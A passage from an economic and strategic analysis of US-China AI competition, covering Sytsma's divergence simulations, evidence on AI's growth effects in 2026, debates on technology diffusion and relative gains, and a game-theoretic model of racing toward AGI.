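| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, widens | 0.015 > 0.005, widens |

How fast the gap changes matters as much as whether it widens or closes. In the flywheel case, the equations show that the gap eventually doubles about once a year if hardware is plentiful and grows by about 17% a year if hardware is scarce. In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, the gap shrinks by only about 2% a year and would take some 32 years to halve, so the follower would remain behind for a generation even while catching up.

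Hardware would probably become scarce quickly in the stable-gap case, because the leader would soon have more uses for AI than its chips could support. If all three gaps start at 0.25, the deployment gap at first grows by about 0.06 a year while the hardware gap shrinks by about 0.01.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times, with every value in a range equally likely. The runs covered head starts of three, six, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment, and each lasted 20 years. Sytsma singled out the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far ahead, the leader's income per person would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years.

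| Head start | Lead closes (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Lead closes (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

About 20% of the leads closed, and between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold gap. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of leads that closed. This is because, in the equations, whether a lead grows or fades depends on whether the system favours the leader or favours copying, not on the size of the initial lead.

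In the remaining 28% of runs, the gap was still growing after 20 years but had not reached a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive too, although the leader was on average only about 30% richer by then. A lead that small would not let either country dictate to the other, so the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap is more useful for judging dominance. The gap is in income per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead would be roughly a 25-fold lead in total output.

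An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Those runs took a median of about 10 years to get there, though some took three. Another 82 runs reached the gap without an explosion, in a median of about 14.5 years. In 80 of them, the leader did it by reinvesting its income in hardware. The other two relied on the development flywheel alone, which is rare because fast deployment normally runs into a hardware shortage.

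These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for λ_x. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it is positive, and every positive value produces an intelligence explosion. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore included an explosion by assumption. About 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If only a fifth of the runs had included an explosion, with the same rates within each group, the overall share would have been about 20% instead of 51%.

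Recent estimates of the chance of an explosion are mostly a little lower than 62.5%, and very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over more research tasks and get more research out of each chip. Each kind of progress must more than offset the extra effort needed to find new ideas, which in Tadepalli's measure means a return above 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for taking over tasks, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives similar odds, about 50%, that improvements in software alone could sustain acceleration. It puts the odds at 65% for improvements in chip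 technology and 80% for producing more chips.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that researchers run short of compute for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whether such a shortage would prevent a software-only intelligence explosion depends largely on how easily more research labour can substitute for compute. If substitution is difficult, an explosion requires such strong returns to past discoveries that a fixed number of human researchers could have started one.

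λ_x describes the gap between two countries, so even an intelligence explosion would not guarantee that it is positive. If both countries automated their research at about the same time, or if the follower could quickly copy the leader's results, AI could improve explosively without the leader pulling away. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. A positive λ_x is probably less likely than an explosion, but the two are closely connected.

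The upper limit of 0.50 for λ_x also looks too high. Sytsma started from the recent pace of software progress, which is a doubling about every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast, adding three times the current pace, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53. But this appears to be the amount added to the gap each year, whereas λ_x is multiplied by the gap. The two are the same only when the gap is 1, which means the leader is about 2.7 times as productive as the follower. For larger gaps, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports.

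The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. At their midpoints, β × ρ is 0.25, while λ_x × λ_z can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative. So with plentiful hardware, the lead would widen at those midpoints however fast the follower copied. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the comparison are almost equal at the midpoints, at about 0.026 and 0.028. Whether a lead closes in this model therefore depends heavily on hardware being scarce.

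So far, the real technology gap shows no clear sign of runaway growth. Chinese models are still months behind American ones, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is only weak evidence against a positive λ_x, because a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up, and because the models in these comparisons had not automated AI research.

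### What the follower could do about a fivefold gap

Sytsma repeated the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, but had the follower intervene when the leader became five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and obstructs its supply chains and construction. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, makes hardware shortages 40% more restrictive, and lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02.

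"Ecosystem containment" instead limits the leader's sales in other countries through technical standards, government purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers. The medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λ_z by 0.02.

| Policy | Averted with an explosion | Average delay | Averted without an explosion | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
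| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Medium denial averted 67.5% of the hundredfold gaps that arose without an explosion, but only 6.2% of those that arose with one. Medium containment averted 14.5% and 0.6%, respectively. Denial works better because it affects technology, hardware and reinvestment, while containment mostly affects deployment.

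Denial does little against an explosion partly because of how the model is set up. It subtracts 0.04 from λ_x, which makes λ_x negative in only 8% of the explosive part of its range. A follower that could slow the leader's research by more than Sytsma assumed, for example by sabotaging its data centres, would do better. The weakness of the results without an explosion is that they come from only about 80 runs.

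Averting a hundredfold gap is also much easier than restoring a balance. Medium containment averted a hundredfold gap in 14.5% of the non-explosive cases, but kept the final gap below 50-fold in only 1.2%. Medium denial kept it below 50-fold in 60.2%. These successes are hard to reconcile with Sytsma's definition, because a lead is not decisive if the follower's feasible policies can stop it from growing.

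Sytsma's main advice to a follower is to act early. When the follower began strong denial while the gap was small, it averted about a quarter of the explosive cases, but that share fell quickly if it waited. Sytsma concludes that a weaker policy adopted early generally does better than a stronger one adopted late. The pattern is less consistent in the cases without an explosion, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

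The equations support a narrower reason for acting early than Sytsma's warning about a closing window suggests. As long as hardware stays either scarce or plentiful, the size of the gap does not affect whether a given change in the parameters reverses the divergence. Acting early leaves a smaller gap and makes it less likely to reach a hundredfold by year 20. The case for acting early may be stronger in practice, because Sytsma assumes that the follower keeps the same power to interfere however poor it becomes, whereas a country with a fifth of its rival's income might have little left to withhold.

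An early policy could also be a mistake, since about half of the runs without an explosion ended with the lead closing anyway. Sytsma suggests that governments watch how fast AI is spreading through the economy, how much income goes back into hardware and how much developers learn from using AI widely, not only new capabilities. Those indicators would help distinguish a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one. But they are hard to observe in a rival, and waiting for good measurements uses up the time when action works best.

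The results have little bearing on American chip controls, because Sytsma's simulations model controls that the follower imposes on the leader, and the United States leads in AI chips and restricts China's access to them. Anthropic attributes the American lead in compute partly to those controls. In the equations, they would raise ψ or slow the follower's catching up through λ_h, and either change would widen the hardware gap. So the 67.5% figure isn't evidence that American controls preserve a balance. It is more relevant to what China might do with its own controls, such as those on minerals, if they were strong enough.

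Sytsma writes that American export controls on frontier AI may be "necessary but not sufficient", because China could gain an advantage through deployment and infrastructure. This makes China a possible leader. The model assumes that the leader starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, so it can't easily represent a rivalry in which each country is ahead in different things.

The model also can't show what harm an intervention would do. It includes only the gaps between leader and follower, so halving the leader's income and doubling the follower's narrow the gap by the same amount. The first would make the world poorer and might provoke retaliation, while the second would make it richer. Sytsma doesn't judge which outcomes are better, and the equations don't include the chance of war.

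### Limits to endless divergence

Sytsma's equations are linear, and nothing in them stops a gap from doubling repeatedly. The gaps are in logarithms, so each doubling squares the underlying ratio. With plentiful hardware, the gaps in the stable-gap case eventually double about every 5.2 years. At that rate, a fivefold income gap would become 25-fold after 5.2 years, 625-fold after 10.4 years and about 390,000-fold after 15.6 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that such curves can describe the early part of a process well and still fail as it approaches its limits.

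The follower might also gain more from copying as the gap grows, since it has more to learn. Sytsma acknowledges that adding this effect to the model would reduce the number of diverging cases and turn endless divergence into a large but finite gap. The most extreme results would then be implausible, but a gap that stopped at 50-fold could still give the leader overwhelming power.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that additional AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work. If AI labour and human labour are equal in the formula, a 10% increase in AI labour raises effective labour by about 5%. Sytsma argues that this limit disappears as AI becomes dominant, but that is true only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity were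 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for different tasks, additional AI would instead add even less as AI became dominant. Once there was ten times as much AI labour as human labour, another 10% increase in AI labour would raise effective labour by less than 0.05%.

This would greatly weaken the routes that depend on deployment. It would do less to stop an intelligence explosion from widening the income gap, because in the model better technology makes all labour more productive, including human labour. Sytsma also assumes that companies can deploy AGI safely and reliably. A leader that lost control of its systems, or slowed down to avoid losing control, could also lose its lead.

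Trade is another missing force that could limit a lead. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) shows that trade can keep countries' relative incomes stable even if technology never spreads. A country that builds up capital faster than others exports more of its products, which lowers their price and makes further investment less profitable. The paper estimates that growing one percentage point faster is associated with a fall of about 0.7 points in the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Similarly, if American AI services became extremely cheap, foreign buyers would get some of the benefit. Sytsma's model can't include this price effect because its economy produces only one good.

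The estimate comes from ordinary growth among countries that specialise in different products. A country whose robots could make nearly everything would depend less on imports and might limit its exports to protect its lead. Still, leaving out trade probably makes the simulated gaps too large if the leader keeps selling to everyone.

In Sytsma's two-bloc model, the leader and follower could each stand for an alliance, but no country can join, leave or switch sides. In reality, a country that felt threatened by a growing lead could look for partners with the chips, minerals or markets it lacked, and the leader could try to win over the same partners by sharing its AI.

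## How AI-driven growth may be divided between the two countries

By late 2026, AI had raised output in both the United States and China, mainly because companies were spending heavily to build it. American companies were buying chips and data centres, and Chinese factories were making some of the parts. There was little evidence that AI had made either economy as a whole more productive, which is the gain that would matter most over 20 years.

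### What AI had added by late 2026

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the US economy with and without the data centre boom that began in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output instead. The boom in technology shares also encouraged people to spend more, which brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

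Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small effects, partly because its equations reflect calmer times. The headline growth figures look stronger. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. But imported chips reduced trade's contribution to growth, and data centres displaced some house building.

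None of this measures whether AI helps people produce more. Furman thinks a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs debatable. American output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew only 0.07% over the same period, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. That figure includes the San Francisco Fed's adjustment for people and machines working harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms were adopting AI quickly, but most used it lightly or not at all.

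Lu Zhe, chief economist at the broker Soochow Securities, has produced the closest Chinese counterpart to Furman's estimate. In Yicai's *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026) ("How does AI drive China's economy?"), Lu subtracts AI-related imports from total AI investment and finds that AI contributed about 0.3 percentage points to China's growth in 2025. A second method also counts the AI industry's suppliers, using official tables of what each industry buys from the others. It gives 0.4 points for 2025, and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026 if the industry keeps growing by 20 to 30% a year.

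Furman's 0.3% is an estimate of how much AI had enlarged the economy after about two years, while Lu Zhe's 0.3 points is an estimate of how much AI added to growth in a single year. Lu Zhe does not subtract what the same workers and money would have produced without AI, so the estimate probably overstates AI's effect. Lu Zhe estimates that AI accounts for under 10% of China's growth and 15 to 20% of America's.

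China has gained mainly through exports. 郑, in *中金：AI链对增长的含义* ("CICC: what the AI supply chain means for growth"), estimates that AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to China's nominal growth in the first four months of 2026, up from 0.4 in 2025. But nominal growth includes price rises, and in the first five months of 2026, China's export prices for electronics rose 21% while quantities rose 12%.

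This dependence on foreign demand is a weakness. If the American boom ended, Furman's model suggests that American growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year, and Chinese factories would lose orders too. Hui Shan, Goldman Sachs's chief China economist, expects AI industries to contribute less to China's growth over time, according to TechNews' *高盛：AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速* (2026).

China invests much less in AI at home than the United States does. *AI has boosted the US economy* (Ji, 2026) reports an estimate by Lu Ting, an economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, that Chinese AI investment exceeds a trillion yuan (about $148 billion) a year. Relative to the size of the economy, that is about a third of the American level. Lu Ting attributes the gap to China's weaker capital markets and other countries' refusal to sell it chips.

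| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers and storage, last quarter of 2025 | $69.2 billion (up 81% in a year) | $8.4 billion (down 8%) | 郑 |
| Capital spending by five large internet companies, first quarter of 2026 | $131.7 billion (up 76%) | $12.4 billion (up 79%) | 郑 |
| AI investment in six Southeast Asian countries, by April 2026 | $51.7 billion | $9.8 billion | 郑 |

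Chinese data on adoption are harder to interpret. CCTV News' *AI为经济增长不断“上分” 看中国经济半年报里的“含智量* (2026) reports that every day China uses hundreds of trillions of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Business use is growing fast, but token counts do not measure how many firms use AI or what they gain from it.

### What the forecasts assume

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates of how much AI will raise GDP within ten years, ranging from 0.9% to 45%. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest economically. The paper suggests that America's lead in AI investment, performance and adoption could produce a second divergence. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same comparison.

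The economist Daron Acemoglu gives the lowest estimate of AI-driven growth. He estimates that businesses will find it profitable to automate about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, saving about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%, and extra investment raises the effect on GDP to between 0.9% and 1.6%. The highest estimates assume that AI will affect every industry.

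| Study in the Council's list | Effect on GDP | Period | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | United States |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 10 years | United States |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | United States |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | World |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 10 years | United States |

The Council argues that AI investment added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. The figure does not rule them out, because it measures spending on AI, while Acemoglu's estimate is of what businesses will gain from using it. A country could build many data centres and gain little from them. Furman's much smaller figure also shows how much of the spending goes to foreign suppliers. The Council's warning that productivity gains come late is better supported,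 since many of the gains in the 1990s resulted from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

None of the Council's nine studies gives a figure for China alone, so they cannot show how the gains would be divided. The study by Cristian Alonso and colleagues comes closest, with an estimated long-run American gain of 4.7% to 19.5%. The gain is highest if AI mostly replaces unskilled workers, in which case the United States' lead over poorer countries widens. China is hard to place in that comparison because it has lower wages than the United States but far more robots.

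Lu Zhe cites foreign forecasts that AI will add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to China's growth in 2026 and 2027, and 3.5 points by 2035. Lu presents the 3.5 points as an increase in the growth rate, but it looks more like the total increase in GDP, since 0.3 points a year would add up to about 3% over ten years.

Most of these studies assume that AI will replace only some human work. The Council leaves AGI, and the explosive growth it might bring, out of its analysis. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an earlier RAND report, considers two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do the work themselves, and people can copy them as needed. New ideas raise productivity in both scenarios, but the number of researchers can grow much faster than the human population only in Agent World.

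Sytsma simulated Agent World and Tool World many times from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A steady 3.8-point difference would make it only about 2.1 times as large. Extreme runs probably explain much of the gap, since Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger in some of them. The median is therefore a better guide to a typical run. Tool World did better in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and compute was scarce.

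Sytsma's 3.8 points measure the difference between AI agents that can replace workers and AI that is only a tool, not between two countries. They would describe a gap between the United States and China only if one country had such agents and the other had only tools, which seems unlikely to last for 20 years when Chinese models are months behind. The size of the gap depended most on how many agents a given amount of compute can run and what share of output a country invests in compute. The American lead in compute could therefore matter more than it does now if AI replaces workers. Sytsma also assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs little, so the results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

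### What spreads the gains and what concentrates them

Trade already gives China part of the gains from American investment. According to 郑, AI-related products made up 22% of Chinese exports and 61% of export growth in the first four months of 2026. For each dollar of electronics that China exports, about 65 cents becomes income in China and 35 cents pays for imports. About 30 of those 65 cents go to workers and another 20 to company profits. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) describes the same effect in other countries that supply American data centres.

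Openly released models spread the gains in both directions, because anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. 郑 reports that Chinese open models have gained a considerable share of use on OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models, because of their low prices. An American company that runs one gets most of the benefit, and the Chinese developer may get nothing. Imitation has a similar effect, because a Chinese company that learns how to build an American product can sell it for less, which benefits customers everywhere.

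Users usually gain much more from a new technology than its inventors do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Competition between AI companies could produce a similar result. But users have to be able to buy the product, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China.

When a company from one country owns a factory in another, both countries share the gains. Suppose an American company opens an automated factory in Malaysia that adds $100 million a year to Malaysian output, of which $30 million goes to local wages, $20 million to taxes and $50 million to the American owner. All $100 million counts towards Malaysia's GDP, although half of it becomes American income, so comparisons of GDP understate what the owner earns. If robots replaced the workers, the owner's share might rise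 to $80 million, and taxes would become Malaysia's main benefit. But the owner's control would be limited, because the Malaysian government could raise the tax or, in a serious dispute, seize the factory.

Ownership of compute works against this spread. When AI does more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines it runs on, and American companies own most of them. Chinese data centres cost less to build, power and staff, but 郑 finds that they produce less computing for the money because their chips are weaker. American companies also dominate the market for paid models, so they have more profit to reinvest.

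The profits from selling AI to China would not change the balance much by themselves. If Chinese customers paid American AI companies 1% of China's GDP every year, that would be about $190 billion, or less than 0.6% of American GDP. How the companies spent the money would matter more, since an extra $190 billion a year would buy a lot of compute. Restricting access reduces this income, but it also denies Chinese firms the much larger gains they might make from using the models.

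### Does wide use matter more than invention?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by using important technologies widely, not by inventing them first. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and are useful in many industries. These technologies take decades to raise productivity because businesses have to reorganise around them.

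Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first because its many skilled mechanics spread iron machinery through the economy, not just to cotton mills. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States had more mechanical engineers and used machine tools in far more industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan fell behind. In all three cases, Ding gives much of the credit to a large supply of competent engineers, because a few brilliant inventors were not enough.

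If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in models matters less than which country's hospitals, banks and factories learn to use AI. Many people think this favours China, because it leads in industrial robots and its engineers can test AI on production lines close to the factories that make the parts. 高 (2026), in *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth*, reports that Beijing has also stepped up its "AI Plus" initiative to get AI into industry. Cheap open models help too, since a small manufacturer can adapt one to its own machines.

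Ding himself is more sceptical about China. In a 2023 paper he argued that it has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy. China's lower wages also make automation less profitable. A robot that costs $30,000 a year saves money if it replaces an American earning $50,000, but not if it replaces a Chinese worker earning $15,000. China has still bought huge numbers of robots, which suggests that low wages are not a decisive obstacle to automation in manufacturing, though they may be in shops and offices.

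Recent Chinese data are mixed. State media reported that investment in information services rose 15.5% in the first half of 2026, but 郑 estimates that investment in the wider information, software and IT sector fell 7.1% in the first five months. The fastest growth has been in making electronics for AI, which shows that China is good at supplying the AI boom but not that the rest of its economy is using AI well.

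AGI could also make Ding's cases a poor guide. Those cases depend on human engineers, who take years to train. An AI system that could redesign a factory by itself would remove much of that delay, and the country with the most compute could then have the most engineering capacity. Ding's argument is convincing for AI that still needs people to install and supervise it, as nearly all AI in use in 2026 does, but much weaker for AI that can do this work alone. Even then, China would still benefit from its factories.

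### What different growth rates would do to the balance

Small differences in growth add up over 20 years. Suppose the American economy is worth $30 trillion and China's $20 trillion, so that the ratio between them is 1.5. If the United States grows 8% a year and China 4%, they reach about $140 trillion and $44 trillion, and the ratio rises to 3.2:

1.5 × (1.08 / 1.04)^20 ≈ 3.2

If China grows 7% instead, it reaches $77 trillion and the ratio is only 1.8. The United States is equally rich in both cases, so the balance depends on how much China shares in the growth.

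The round numbers slightly overstate the size of China's economy relative to America's. Furman's figures imply an American economy of about $34 trillion, and Zawya puts China's at $19 trillion. Starting from these figures, the ratio of American to Chinese output would reach 3.8 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

Purchasing-power parity changes the starting point much more. It values the same haircut or tonne of cement at the same price in both countries, which puts China's economy at about $40 trillion and the ratio at about 0.75. Market exchange rates are better for judging what each country can buy from abroad, such as chips, while purchasing-power parity is better for what it can produce at home, including soldiers, ships and power stations.

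| Annual growth: US, China | Ratio after 20 years, market exchange rates (1.5 at the start) | Ratio after 20 years, purchasing-power parity (0.75 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, 4% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 8%, 7% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4%, 8% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2%, 3.7% | 1.1 | 0.54 |

The last row is close to what might happen if AI changed little. The IMF (2026) projects that China's growth will slow from 4.5% in 2026 to 3.7% in 2029, and 2% is a normal rate for the United States. If China kept growing at 3.7% and the United States at 2%, the American lead at market exchange rates would almost disappear. To keep the ratio between the two economies constant, AI would have to add about 1.7 points more to American growth than to Chinese growth each year. China's growth will probably keep slowing after 2029, which would reduce the difference needed.

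These growth rates are all constant, but fully automated economies might grow faster as they get larger. Changes in exchange rates can also alter the first column even if output stays the same. If the yuan rose by 20% against the dollar, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.25.

### At what ratio does size become dominance?

History offers no clear threshold at which an economic lead becomes dominance. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820, yet Britain defeated China in the First Opium War two decades later. China's economy was large because it had many people, and most of what they produced went on feeding them. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore measures power by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If the US economy is $30 trillion and China's is $20 trillion, and China has four times as many people,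 the United States would be about nine times as powerful. At purchasing-power parity, it would be only a little over twice as powerful. The United States can't dictate to China, so even a ninefold lead on Beckley's measure falls short of dominance.

Military spending gives a rough idea of how large an economic lead must be before it becomes hard to resist. The United States spends about 3% of its GDP on defence. If its economy were 3.2 times the size of China's, China would have to spend nearly 10% of its own GDP to match it. The Soviet Union spent about that share or more for decades to keep up a military rivalry, which did great harm to its people. If the US economy were 10 times the size of China's, China would need to spend 30%, which countries have sustained only in major wars. A strained balance therefore looks possible at a ratio of about 3, but a ratio of 10 looks much closer to dominance.

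China would not have to match US military spending dollar for dollar, though. It needs enough nuclear weapons that some would survive an attack, and enough other forces to defend its own region, while the United States has commitments around the world. Chinese ships and soldiers also cost less.

The country with the larger economy could gain influence over other countries well before it could coerce its main rival, by offering them bigger loans, a bigger market and more compute, and threatening to withdraw them. If the US economy were 3.2 times the size of China's, the United States could outspend China on such offers while spending a smaller share of its income, and countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia might find it hard to refuse.

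## Why each side may refuse cooperation that would make both richer

The United States and China may reject a trade or technology deal that would make both countries richer, because each government also cares how much the other gains. American restrictions on chips and AI models cost American companies sales, but Washington accepts this partly because Chinese companies lose more. The same concern affects proposals to slow AI development. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

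### When the gap matters more than the gain

In the 1980s, many scholars thought the main obstacle to international cooperation was cheating, which treaties and institutions could help detect. The political scientist Joseph Grieco disagreed in his 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. He argued that because no world government protects states from each other, they care about their relative gains (how much they gain compared with another country) as well as their absolute gains (how much they gain themselves). A state may therefore turn down a deal that nobody would cheat on if its partner would gain more and could later become an enemy.

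Grieco put this in a simple formula. If V is a country's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much the country minds falling behind, the deal is worth

V − k(W − V)

Suppose a deal gives the United States 10 and China 6. China values the deal at 6 − 4k, where 4 is the gap between the two gains and k is the weight China puts on that gap. If k is 1, the deal is worth 2 to China, and China accepts. If k is above 1.5, the value is negative and China refuses, although the deal would have made it richer by 6. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and high between long-standing adversaries.

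A side payment could make the deal acceptable to China. With k at 2, China would be just willing to accept if the United States gave it 0.4 of its gain of 10, leaving the United States with 9.6 and China with 6.4. But the two governments would have to agree on what each was gaining, and nobody knows in advance what a shipment of chips or access to a model will be worth. They might also measure the gap differently, for example by the ratio of their economies rather than the difference in their gains. If the American economy starts at 30 and China's at 20, the original deal raises that ratio only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.54. Splitting the gains equally would reduce it to 1.36, so the United States could see a relative decline in a split that China thought was fair.

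Relative gains matter most when only two countries are involved, as Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. With more countries, refusing an unequal deal may not stop a rival from making a similar one with another country. If China refused the deal above and the United States made it with India, the United States would still gain 10 and China would gain nothing. The AI rivalry is close to the two-country case because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, but other countries still matter because both need foreign suppliers and customers.

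Robert Powell, another political scientist, explained in 1991 why states might care about relative gains. In his model, two states first decide whether to cooperate economically and then whether to fight. Unequal gains are dangerous if the state that gained more can turn its advantage into military force and benefit from a war. If war would leave even that state worse off, its rival can safely accept the smaller share.

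Suppose two countries each hold half of something worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. If their chances are equal, neither gains by attacking. Now suppose an unequal deal raises one country's chance of winning to 60%. Attacking would bring it 60 on average, minus the cost of the war, compared with 50 from peace, so it would profit from any war that cost it less than 10. If the war would cost it 40, the other country has little to fear from the deal.

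This means k depends on the security situation and is not a fixed preference, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues in reviewing Powell's work. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China enormously destructive, which should keep k fairly low. James Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, expects AGI to leave this unchanged, because no country could rely on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons or stopping those launched in return. If Fearon is right, both countries can tolerate quite unequal gains. Aschenbrenner instead expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, and a government that agrees with him has reason to treat every large chip sale as a military matter. Karl Mueller, also in the Perry World House volume, adds that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong.

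### RAND's game of racing and caution

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the race to a single decision. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. The result depends on four quantities:

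- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which uses the technology once it spreads.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is below 50%, which is each country's chance when both choose the same pace.
- c is the cost of the dangers that acceleration brings, such as misuse, loss of control or war. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

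A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. It is worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which both countries may stay cautious or both may race. In either outcome, neither country can do better by changing course alone.

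To illustrate the difference, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 before counting the danger.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 45 each |
| Only one accelerates | 78 for the one that accelerates, 42 for the other | 63 for the one that accelerates, 27 for the other |

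If the cost is 10, a country can raise its payoff from 70 to 78 by abandoning mutual caution. If the cost is 25, abandoning it would lower the payoff to 63, so caution can last. But a race can also last, because slowing down alone would reduce a country's payoff from 45 to 27.

Greater danger is therefore not enough to stop a race. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is constrained. The payoffs in the RAND example imply that caution is the better choice if the chance that the other country is also cautious exceeds 18/c, which is 72% when the cost c is 25 and 30% when it is 60.

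A side that feared living under a dominant rival if it came second might put B at 10 instead of 40. Accelerating alone would then be worth 27, more than the cost of 25, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. If the benefits of AGI spread so widely that B was 70, accelerating would be worth only 9, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual caution stable. Trade and diffusion could therefore weaken the incentive to race as well as spread growth.

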